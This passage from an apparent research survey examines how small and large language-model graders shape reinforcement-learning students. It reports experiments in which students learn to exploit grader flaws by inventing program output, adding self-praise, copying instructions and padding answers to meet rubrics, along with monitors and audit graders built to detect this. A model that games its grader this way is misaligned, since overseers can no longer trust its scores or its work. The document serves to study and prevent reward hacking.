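Because large graders are expensive, developers often fine-tune a small one on a larger model's verdicts and written critiques. The small grader can inherit the larger model's preference for its own responses. Liu and colleagues compared two graders that differed only in whether they were trained on judgements by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The grader trained on GPT-4's judgements did slightly better on two ordinary tests, including MT-Bench, where it scored 70.0% against 69.5%. But on pairs that included a faulty response from GPT-4, it chose the faulty response 82% of the time, compared with 73% for the other grader.

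The researchers then kept only the training examples on which both teachers had chosen the same winner. The grader taught by GPT-4 still picked the faulty response more often, 82% of the time against 77% for the other grader, so the wording of the critiques passed on some of the bias. Both graders did far worse than a coin flip, though, and the difference between them is small by comparison, so most of this weakness would remain even if GPT-4 had no self-preference to pass on.

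### Do students take on the grader's style?

GRPO can amplify a grader's slight preference for familiar-sounding text because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the responses in a group are otherwise equally good, this preference can affect training as much as a large difference in quality would.

There is little direct evidence. The closest experiment is *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which the grader was the student's own base model with a planted preference for a certain animal. The student wrote sequences of items such as numbers and trained with GRPO on the grader's scores, and its own preference shifted towards the grader's animal. In one set of runs with a Llama student, this shift occurred in six of eight pairs, and in all eight under a different form of the reward.

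*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that traits transferred less strongly from grader to student when the grader wrote out its choice between two of the student's responses. When the grader was only prompted to favour a trait, the student did not acquire it to any significant degree. Graders whose preference came from training passed on more of it.

Both experiments used graders closely related to the student, and a favourite animal is a different kind of trait from a writing style. Neither experiment shows whether a student trained with GRPO comes to write like a larger, unrelated grader. To find out, researchers would have to train matched students under different graders and compare the students' writing with each grader's.

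### Repeated calls and panels

A grader may give the same response a 6 on one call and an 8 on the next. Averaging reduces this noise. If single grades have a standard deviation of one point, the average of four calls has a standard deviation of half a point, and the average of nine has a third of a point. But if a grader gives long answers an extra point on every call, averaging does not reduce that bias at all.

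Majority votes can make a bias worse, because voting favours whichever verdict the grader already gives more often. If a grader accepts a particular correct answer on 80% of calls, a majority of five calls accepts it 94% of the time. If it accepts a particular wrong answer on 60% of calls, the majority accepts it 68% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues combined written reasoning with a vote over five calls to grade contentless responses. Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. They introduced both changes at once, so the rise may have come from the reasoning rather than the vote.

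The order of two responses biases graders in a way that looks like noise. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, graders chose a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order. Random indecision cannot explain this rate, because a grader that picks response A with probability $p$ in either order gives different verdicts with probability $2p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 50%. The graders chose the response shown first 78% of the time. Presenting both orders cancels this preference, but a pair with a different winner in each order then counts as a tie and gives GRPO no information about which response is better.

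A panel of different models should help if the models make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority vote of 100 people.

The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.39. The formula that Xin applied to errors within a GRPO group gives the number of independent votes that nine such graders are worth:

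$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=2.18$$

A panel of graders with this correlation is equivalent to fewer than $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, independent graders, no matter how many a developer adds. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. Independent graders with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine graders agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

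Ambiguity in some of these items explains little of the result, though a grader that disagrees with the human majority on them is not clearly wrong. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine graders were worth 2.67 votes. They were worth 1.99 on a different test, where they chose the better of two responses and the panel was right 92.7% of the time. Ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8.

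Choosing graders from different companies did not make their errors independent. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel with one grader per family was worth only 1.93 independent votes. Having graders write out their reasoning raised the correlation, and weighting votes by each grader's known accuracy barely helped. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better 3.51 votes for a panel of ten open models, and also found that neither model family nor prompt style simply explains the shared errors.

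A panel can still cancel one member's peculiarity, such as a preference for text from its own model family, but it does much less against errors that most models make. An audit grader can also share such errors with the training grader, so its approval of an answer the training grader approved is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent graders would be.

### What the student will write

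A grader's results on a fixed test depend on which responses the researchers included and in what proportions. During training, the grader scores the student's responses instead, and their mix changes as the student learns. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty responses matters only if the student sometimes leaves the answer blank.

Rare responses are the hardest for a test set to cover. If a student writes a certain kind of wrong answer once in 10,000 attempts, a test set of 1,000 answers will probably miss it. But in training with batches of 8,192 responses, the size used for DeepSeek-R1, that kind of answer appears in more than half of the batches. Adversarial tests have the opposite weakness, since they can produce strings that fool the grader but that no student would ever write.

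Gupta and Joshi think fixed tests probably understate how often a student produces exploitable errors, but they found no study that measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

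## Experiments that plant known errors in the grades

When a student model gets worse while training on a larger model's grades, the cause is hard to find because the true reward is unknown and the grader may have several faults at once. Some researchers therefore start with a task that can be checked exactly, such as a sum or a short program with unit tests. They alter the check's results by a rule they choose, train the student on the altered results, and use the original results to measure the true reward. They then compare this student with a second one trained on the original results.

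Rad and colleagues used this design to reverse the verdicts on individual responses at random. Other experiments plant errors that affect every response to a question, or errors that depend on what the student writes.

### Random errors on responses and on whole questions

In the PPO experiment mentioned earlier, from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed every grade on some of the mathematics questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with grades reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with exact grades. They also report that it learned nothing at 50%, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

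The difference between the two students may come from how well the task suited each one before training. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B still did reasonably well in mathematics when the rewards had nothing to do with correctness, while Llama-3.1-8B made no meaningful progress. Both models improved with random rewards on two sets of logic tasks that suited them, but neither did on harder logic problems. Some researchers suspect that Qwen models had seen the mathematics tests during pretraining, but that alone would not explain the logic results.

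In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared errors on whole groups with errors within groups. Their students wrote short Python programs, and each program's grade was the share of its three unit tests that it passed. The researchers reversed 10% of the test results in four ways. The table gives the students' final scores on 90 other problems, measured with the exact tests.

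| What the researchers reversed | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | GLM4, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for a whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for a whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors inside a group did more harm than reversals of whole groups, although each result for them comes from only one or two runs. The way GRPO computes advantages may explain the difference. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one, so it keeps its direction as long as $p$ is below one half. At 10%, nine groups in ten also contain no errors. When responses are reversed separately at the same rate, only $0.9^{16}$, or 19%, of this experiment's groups of sixteen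 contain no errors, and in the rest the student gets a wrong ranking of its own answers.

With whole groups reversed, the Qwen student's score late in training fell from 0.890 to 0.884 at an error rate of 20%, 0.870 at 30% and 0.806 at 40%. At 50% it fell to 0.355, below the untrained student's 0.487. The student trained at 40% therefore kept about four fifths of the improvement, although the average advantage was only a fifth of its normal size. Some of that improvement may have little to do with programming, because a response without a code block lost a quarter of a point and the researchers never reversed this penalty. The results are also imprecise. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018.

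The researchers redrew the errors each time a question came up, so no question had a permanently wrong grade. A real grader that misjudges a question will usually misjudge it again the next time.

They also varied false positives and false negatives separately, but this part of the experiment cannot show which kind does more harm. For each group, they made one random draw to decide whether to turn every failed test into a pass, and another to decide whether to turn every pass into a failure. If only one of these changes happens, all the grades are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. If both happen, the grades are reversed. With rates of 30% and 5%, a group's grades are unchanged 66.5% of the time, all equal 32% of the time and reversed 1.5% of the time. These percentages are the same whether the 30% rate applies to false positives or false negatives.

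### A small and a large grader on the same task

Plesner and colleagues then replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The student, again Qwen3 8B, finished at 0.869 with a 30-billion-parameter grader, close to the 0.884 it reached with exact tests. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, it peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps and then declined to 0.652, while the grades it received kept rising.

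This is one of the few direct comparisons of a grader larger than the student with one that is smaller, and the larger one did better. But each grader had only one run, and we can't tell which of the small grader's faults caused the harm. Both graders accepted more than 90% of the correct answers. The small one had lower precision, meaning that a smaller share of the answers it accepted were correct. However, the researchers measured each grader on the answers of the student it had trained, and precision falls when a student gets worse, even if the grader stays the same. A grader that accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a precision of 95% if the student is right 80% of the time, and 83% if the student is right half the time.

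### Wrong reference answers

A grader that compares answers with a reference repeats every mistake in the reference, however capable the grader is. When the reference is wrong, the grader rejects the right answer and accepts the reference's wrong one. The harm depends on how often the student gives that wrong answer.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong reference answers that the student often gives. The reference answers in their data set were all supposed to be errors made by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 7-billion-parameter model they then trained. Earlier researchers had trained on this data with little loss of performance and concluded that wrong labels do limited harm. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the "wrong" answers and found that eight were right, either because the problem had more than one valid answer or because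 the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent form. With the help of GPT-5 Pro and manual checks, they removed 16.4% of the data and kept 12,769 problems whose reference answers were wrong.

After training on these labels, the student scored 9.0 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct labels, and 10.0 points lower on AIME problems. It did no better than a student rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. This casts doubt on other reports of students improving after training on bad grades, because part of that improvement may come from learning the answer format. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, starting at 1.5 points when a tenth were wrong.

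During training, the student's average grade was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones, because the wrong labels were errors it had made before and could easily repeat. Its answers also became shorter and less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which training rewards the mistakes the student already tends to make, and the student then explores fewer alternatives. Using random integers as labels did even more damage and left the student worse than it was before training.

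*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a milder outcome for some students. The researchers replaced the labels with each model's most frequent wrong answer. Llama models earned high grades in training but did poorly on new questions, while Qwen models still improved on new questions even when almost every label was corrupted. The two papers are hard to reconcile fully. The second used its own checking program to decide which answers were wrong, so some of its "wrong" labels may also have been right.

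Wrong references are common in real data sets. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Models of 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate when trained on the corrected examples than when trained on the originals.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, from ETH Zurich, is the most thorough test of systematic errors. The students were two base models, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters and Olmo 3 with 7 billion. They worked out sums of three to six terms, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program checked the answers exactly, and the researchers added one false rule at a time to its grading. Each student trained for 500 steps with DAPO, in groups of four. The table gives the share of new sums each student got right on a single attempt.

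| Planted error | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Olmo 3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accept 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Reject 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Reject right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accept answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accept any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
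| Accept any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The researchers distinguish three outcomes. With a **delay**, the true reward rises more slowly but ends near the level of a run with exact grades. Random errors mostly caused a delay, though when the check rejected half of Olmo 3's right answers, the model was still well behind after 500 steps. The rule against the formula marker also caused only a delay, because the student stopped using the marker and then learned normally.

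A model can still learn from a grader that rejects nearly everything. In one run, the rule rejected all right answers written in English, so almost every correct response scored zero at first. The Qwen student learned to answer in Chinese. Olmo 3 instead filled its responses with repeated English words, which caused the language-identification program to misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic.

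With a **plateau**, the true reward rises and then stops rising while it is still too low. If the right answer is 79.637 and the check accepts anything within 10%, an answer of 75 gets full marks. By about step 50, the check was accepting nearly every wrong answer the students gave. In most groups, all four responses then had a grade of 1, so their advantages were zero and training did not push the students toward more exact answers.

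In a **collapse**, the true reward falls, sometimes to almost nothing. Two of the planted errors each guaranteed a full grade for including a single word, "Certainly" or "python", but the students used the two words differently. They opened with "Certainly" and then did the sum, usually correctly. To include "python", they wrote something like a program and invented its output, which was −33.054 in one response to the sum above. Invented output received the same grade as a correct calculation, and the students stopped calculating.

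The pattern was the same with a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and with Dr. GRPO in place of DAPO. Size alone did not protect the student from the planted errors, at least on this task.

### Why the starting error rate does not predict the outcome

The ETH researchers proposed a measure of whether a trigger goes together with good work. They call it the conditional advantage. Take all the responses that contain the trigger $t$, calculate the advantage each would have with exact grades, and average them:

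$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}A_i^{*}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses with the trigger and $A_i^{*}$ is the advantage of response $i$ under the exact check. In a group with two right and two wrong answers, the right ones have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. The conditional advantage of a trigger phrase is then 1/3 if it occurs in both right answers and one wrong answer, and −1/3 if it occurs in one right answer and both wrong ones.

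To test the measure, the researchers picked three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained Olmo student's responses. They trained about 60 students, each with a check that accepted any response containing one of the phrases. Four of the runs show the range of outcomes.

| Phrase that guaranteed a full grade | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
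|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. For example, "to the result" appears in ordinary working ("add 740.756 to the result"), so a student that used it more often was still doing arithmetic. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were frequent at the start. For example, "reason step by" came from the instructions, and the student ended up repeatedly copying the instructions without answering.

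Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage did no harm. The researchers' explanation is that exact grades would not have favoured such phrases, so training made them rarer. That explanation seems incomplete, because the altered check gave full marks to every response containing such a phrase. Another likely reason is that the student was getting better at the sums, and once the other responses in a group are right, a response with the phrase no longer gets an above-average grade.

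Two of the four phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, and their starting frequencies differ only by a factor of about two, yet one run ended at 0.89 and the other at 0.02. A developer who measured the error rate before training would have had little warning of this difference. In another comparison, the researchers halved the range of the rule that accepts answers close to the right one, so that it accepted only answers that were too high, or only those that were too low. The halved rule made fewer errors at the start, but the students trained on it did worse than those trained on the full range, especially Olmo 3. Halving the range moves its centre off the right answer, which draws the student away from that answer.

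The outcome also depends on the student. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters never wrote "python", so the rule that had made the other students collapse had no effect on it. But it collapsed under most of the rules that accepted near misses, which had only limited the base models' improvement. It could already produce nearly right answers, and these rules gave no extra reward for correct ones.

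The trigger's reliability also matters. When the check accepted "python" only 80% of the time, training was slow but did not collapse completely. At 50%, where a correct sum was more likely to earn a high grade, the students did not exploit the word at all.

Using the exact check on one step in ten was enough to let the student keep improving, after a delay, in cases where it would otherwise have plateaued. When the trigger was "python", this only slowed the collapse, and the researchers had to use the exact check on every second step to prevent it. In most of these runs, the student still included the trigger in nearly every response but learned to combine it with correct working.

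### Biases planted in a rubric grader

Unlike arithmetic, most tasks for which developers need large graders don't have exact answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the grades for such tasks in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The student was Qwen3-4B, and the grader was Qwen3.5-27B, which is nearly seven times as large. In their test environment, CHERRL, the grader first scores a response against a rubric. A second call to the same model checks for one feature unrelated to quality and adds 0.5 to the score if the feature is found. The student receives only the total.

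The rubric score is used in place of the true reward. It is less reliable than an exact check because it comes from a language model that makes its own errors, but the gap between the two scores shows how much of the grade comes from the planted bias.

The researchers planted four biases in the grades, which favored certain words, a fixed format, good wishes to the reader, or praise of the response itself. They tested each bias separately in training on general instructions and on health questions. The student exploited the bias in six of the eight cases.

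| Training task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Good wishes | | Did not occur |
| Health | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Format | | Did not occur |

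The researchers marked the start of hacking as the step when both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had passed set thresholds. They suspect that the student missed two biases because its responses to instructions rarely included good wishes and its answers to health questions rarely used the required format.

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. If half the successful responses have it (odds of 1 to 1) and a third of the unsuccessful ones do (odds of 1 to 2), the ratio is 2. On both tasks, hacking began sooner when the ratio was higher. This result comes from only six runs, but it fits the findings on arithmetic that training on good answers also spreads whatever habits come with them, and that a biased grader can then reward those habits.

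Once hacking began, its speed depended on how easily the student could produce the feature. When the researchers directly asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for words, good wishes and self-praise, but only 66% of the time for the format. In training, the format spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of the high-scoring responses, even when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

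The biases made the student less capable. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, Qwen3-4B improved from 42.8 to 47.4 with unbiased grades but fell to 36.1 when the grader rewarded self-praise. A different test could have missed the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to general requests, the student that had learned self-praise from the instruction task scored 10.5, while the one with unbiased grades scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the evaluating model also gave higher scores for these habits, which is the weakness of using a language model to check the student.

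They also built an agent to find when hacking began, using the training records. It could read the questions, the responses, the rubrics and the total grades, but not the separate bonus. It compared early responses with late ones, guessed at a shortcut, counted how often the shortcut occurred, and then narrowed down the step at which it began to spread. The best version found hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step differed from the reference by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed hacking in three of the six runs. Because all six runs contained hacking, the comparison does not measure false alarms.

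### Exposure: which flaw a student finds first

Researchers devised every bias in CHERRL and every false rule in the arithmetic runs, but a natural grader has many weaknesses that nobody has fully listed. They may work only on some questions, and they may interact. Even two planted errors can interact in ways that are hard to foresee. When the ETH researchers combined the rule against English with the reward for "Certainly", the Qwen student switched to Chinese, never needed the English word, and was only delayed, while Olmo 3 collapsed completely. Experiments with planted errors can show what a given fault does to a student, but not which faults a large grader has or whether a student would ever come across them.

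Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, came closer to the natural case by leaving the grader unmodified and changing the student. They tested seven existing graders, with between 0.5 and 35 billion parameters, on 14 kinds of empty answer, including a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" and a bare claim that the answer is correct. The largest grader, Qwen3.6-35B, accepted the brace on 84.7% of 471 mathematics problems but accepted almost none of the other strings. The student was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

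Their hypothesis was that a student finds a flaw in proportion to what they call its exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times \text{FPR}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the student's responses that follow the pattern before training, FPR is the share of those responses that the grader accepts, and $N$ is the number of responses per training step (256). A pattern that makes up 4% of responses and is accepted 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1, which means the grader gives it about six undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that is accepted 95% of the time but makes up only 0.3% of responses has an exposure of 0.7.

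Only 19 of the unmodified student's 174,760 responses fitted any of the 14 patterns. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the student on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the empty strings, each at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%. They rotated the rates between three versions of the student, so that every pattern was rare in one version and common in another. They kept the grader's error rates fixed so they could separate the effect of how often the student wrote each pattern from the effect of the grader's flaws.

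The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Four graders were each used to train the three versions on hard and on easy questions, three more graders were used on hard questions only, and three runs used a student without any planted strings. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

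In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the student first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the grader accepted most often in six of the runs, and the one the student wrote most often in two. Testing the grader alone would therefore have identified the wrong pattern half the time. The grader's overall accuracy was no better as a guide. Of two related 1.5-billion-parameter graders, the one that was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%) led to exploitation in all three hard runs, while the other led to it in one.

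The researchers then recorded predictions before training. In six runs they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, and exposure correctly predicted which one the student would exploit first in all six. Two of these runs used a 7-billion-parameter grader, more than four times the size of the student. The grader accepted "Thought process:" more often than the brace, but the student wrote the brace more often and exploited it first. In four other runs the researchers blocked one pattern by rule, as a developer might after finding a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the student would exploit next in three of the four.

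None of the 12 runs on easy questions led to exploitation, even for patterns with an exposure as high as 9.4. The formula for hard questions accounts for much of this. Early in training, the more vulnerable graders accepted about a fifth of all responses to hard questions and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones, so an accepted trick had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on a hard question as on an easy one. A pattern also raises the expected grade only if it passes more often than the student's usual answer. One that passes 60% of the time does much better than the usual answer to a hard question but slightly worse than the usual answer to an easy one. The hard and easy questions came partly from different sources, which may also have contributed.

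Exposure describes the student at the start of training, so it predicts only which flawed pattern spreads first. In several runs, a second pattern later replaced the first. Once most answers in a group contain the first pattern, those answers no longer score above the group's average. A pattern that the grader accepts more often can then spread, provided the student still writes it occasionally.

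In the main runs, the student did not learn to exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92, but that figure is probably not a safe limit. Each pattern it did exploit had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before exploitation began. A pattern with low exposure can't be rewarded that often in 300 steps, but it could be in a longer run. The unmodified student's exposure was below 0.03 even if the grader accepted every empty answer, and the runs without planted strings showed no exploitation. A developer's student could have a higher exposure because of its fine-tuning data, or it could find a pattern that was not among the 14.

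## Experiments that check the training grader against a stronger one

Most of the experiments so far used either questions with exact answers or errors that the researchers planted. To study an ordinary grader on open-ended tasks, researchers train a student on its scores and use a stronger model as the audit grader, which scores the student's responses at intervals. If the training grader's scores keep rising while the audit scores fall, the student is probably exploiting the training grader's errors.

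The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton applied it to reward models. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and used the smaller models' scores to train the student. During training, the student's score from the small model kept rising, while its score from the large model rose and then fell.

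### Evidence that a model's grades can help

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO on open-ended questions in medicine and science, with a grader that checked each response against a rubric for that question. Several later experiments reuse its questions. The rubric's quality matters as well as the grader's. In results cited by Gupta and Joshi, student models scored 35.9 on HealthBench after training with rubrics based on reference answers, and 32.0 with rubrics written without them.

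In mathematics, a student trained on a large model's grades has done slightly better than one trained on a program's. In *iGRPO*, Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter student with a two-stage version of GRPO. The student first writes several drafts, the software adds the highest-scoring draft to the question, and GRPO then trains the student on its attempts to improve on that draft. With a program that gave 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise, the student averaged 69.87% on six mathematics tests. With OpenAI's GPT-5 scoring each solution between 0 and 1, it averaged 70.81% and did better on all six tests.

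The tests have known answers, so lenient grading by GPT-5 cannot explain the gain. The researchers think GPT-5 gave partial credit to nearly right solutions, which the student could then correct in the second stage. However, the gain is under one percentage point, and the run was short. One pass through 7,500 problems makes fewer than 60 batches, while students in the experiments below often took hundreds of steps to start exploiting their graders.

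### A weak and a strong grader on the same rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with two graders. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, whose size OpenAI has not published, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion parameters. Each student trained on either 12,519 medical or 19,806 science questions, with a group size of 16. The audit panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 used the same rubrics and grading prompt as the training graders.

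Before training, the researchers compared the graders' verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts. On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel 82.9% of the time. In 10.3% of cases it accepted a criterion that the panel rejected, and in 6.8% it rejected one that the panel accepted. The three figures add up to 100%, so the last two are shares of all verdicts. The error rates in Youden's J have smaller denominators. The false-positive rate, for example, is the share of unmet criteria that the grader accepts.

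If responses met half of the medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini's error rates would be 20.6% and 13.6%, for a J of 0.66. If they met a quarter, J would be 0.59. No split between met and unmet criteria gives a J above 0.66 for medicine or 0.57 for science. The earlier values for a weak language model on rubrics, 0.83 and 0.76, are too high because they were calculated as if the shares were error rates.

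To measure exploitation during training, the researchers tested the student on 300 held-out questions every 25 steps. They looked only at new credits, which are criteria that the training grader accepted in the current test but had rejected in the previous one. A new credit counts as wrong if all three panel members reject it. If the new credits have a total weight of 10 and the wrong ones have a weight of 4, the share of wrong credits is 40%.

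| Measure | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Wrong share of new credits, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Best score on HealthBench | 0.293, at step 200 | 0.319, at step 350 |
| Score on HealthBench at the end | 0.277 | 0.316 |
| Growth in response length, medicine | 4.1 times | 2.8 times |

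The wrong share could rise even if the student never learned to exploit the grader. Once a student has mastered the easy criteria, it has fewer genuine credits left to gain, so mistaken ones make up more of the total. But the student trained with the strong grader also mastered the easy criteria, and its wrong share did not rise.

HealthBench supports the same conclusion with a different set of questions, rubrics written by physicians, and GPT-4.1 as the grader. The untrained student scored about 0.23, so training with either grader helped at first. The student trained with the weak grader then lost a quarter of its gain.

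A larger student did not solve the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained students of 14 and 32 billion parameters on GPT-4o-mini's medical grades, the wrong share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the panel gave the larger students higher scores.

The researchers had language models sort 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. Suppose a criterion requires a response to say that ice is less dense than water and to explain why. In 36.0% of cases, the grader accepted a response that met only part of the criterion, such as one that mentions the lower density but gives no reason. In 34.6%, the grader filled in something the response had left out, such as the conclusion about density when the response says only that ice has an open structure. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted something related but different, such as a passage on how icebergs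 drift. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared all the graders with human experts on a separate set of responses, using a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. GPT-OSS-120B thus agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. The panel may therefore have been wrong to reject some of GPT-OSS-120B's credits, although requiring all three members to reject a credit reduces that risk. The researchers also ran each setting only once.

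### What the rubric leaves out

A student can satisfy every criterion in a rubric and still write a poor answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical answers from the student trained with GPT-OSS-120B to those from the untrained student. The panel preferred the trained student on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained student on 78.4% when it didn't.

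On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained student gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the stronger one. Scores for science answers fell less, but the panel still preferred the untrained student's answers more often.

The researchers trace this to the content of the rubrics. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and under 9% was on avoiding faults or being correct. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the student went from meeting 27.6% of the inclusion criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew longer and contained more false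 claims. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not test whether rubrics with more penalties would prevent the problem.

The comparison without rubrics also wasn't neutral, because its instructions asked the panel to rate conciseness and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. A reader who wanted thorough answers might disagree with some of the verdicts, but that preference is a weaker excuse for the loss of factual correctness.

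HealthBench cannot settle the question, because about three quarters of its rubric weight also rewards answers for including more. A student that learned to do this would score higher even if readers liked its answers less.

### A warning sign from the student's own probabilities

Auditing with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper signal. They put the rubric in the student's prompt and had it write responses. They then calculated how probable each token of those responses would have been with and without the rubric:

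$$\Delta=\text{average of }\big[\log p(\text{token without the rubric})-\log p(\text{token with the rubric})\big]$$

If a token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.2 without it, its contribution is −0.92. As $\Delta$ approaches zero, the student's normal writing becomes more like what it writes when it can see the rubric.

In all four main runs, $\Delta$ had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. The weak grader's scores kept rising until almost the end of training, so they gave no reason to stop. However, $\Delta$ measures progress towards answers that follow the rubric, so it probably cannot detect faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

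### Dropping part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same divergence with students of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini was again the training grader, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, was the audit grader. Both scored the student every 20 steps on questions from a different source than the training data. On hard medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter student's audit score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%.

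A gap between two graders does not prove reward hacking, since one may be stricter. But a fixed difference in strictness would not make one score fall while the other rises. The audit grader's errors could still change as the student's writing changes, so Yang and colleagues also examined the responses. Late in training, many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. In science, every response reached the length limit.

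To counter this, they leave a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step. A standard set of headings may satisfy "well organised" on every question, but it earns credit only at steps where the reward includes that criterion. The reward must use the same criteria for every response in a group, because GRPO compares their grades.

The next table gives the audit scores. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

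| Student | Questions | Peak, full rubric | Late, full rubric | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
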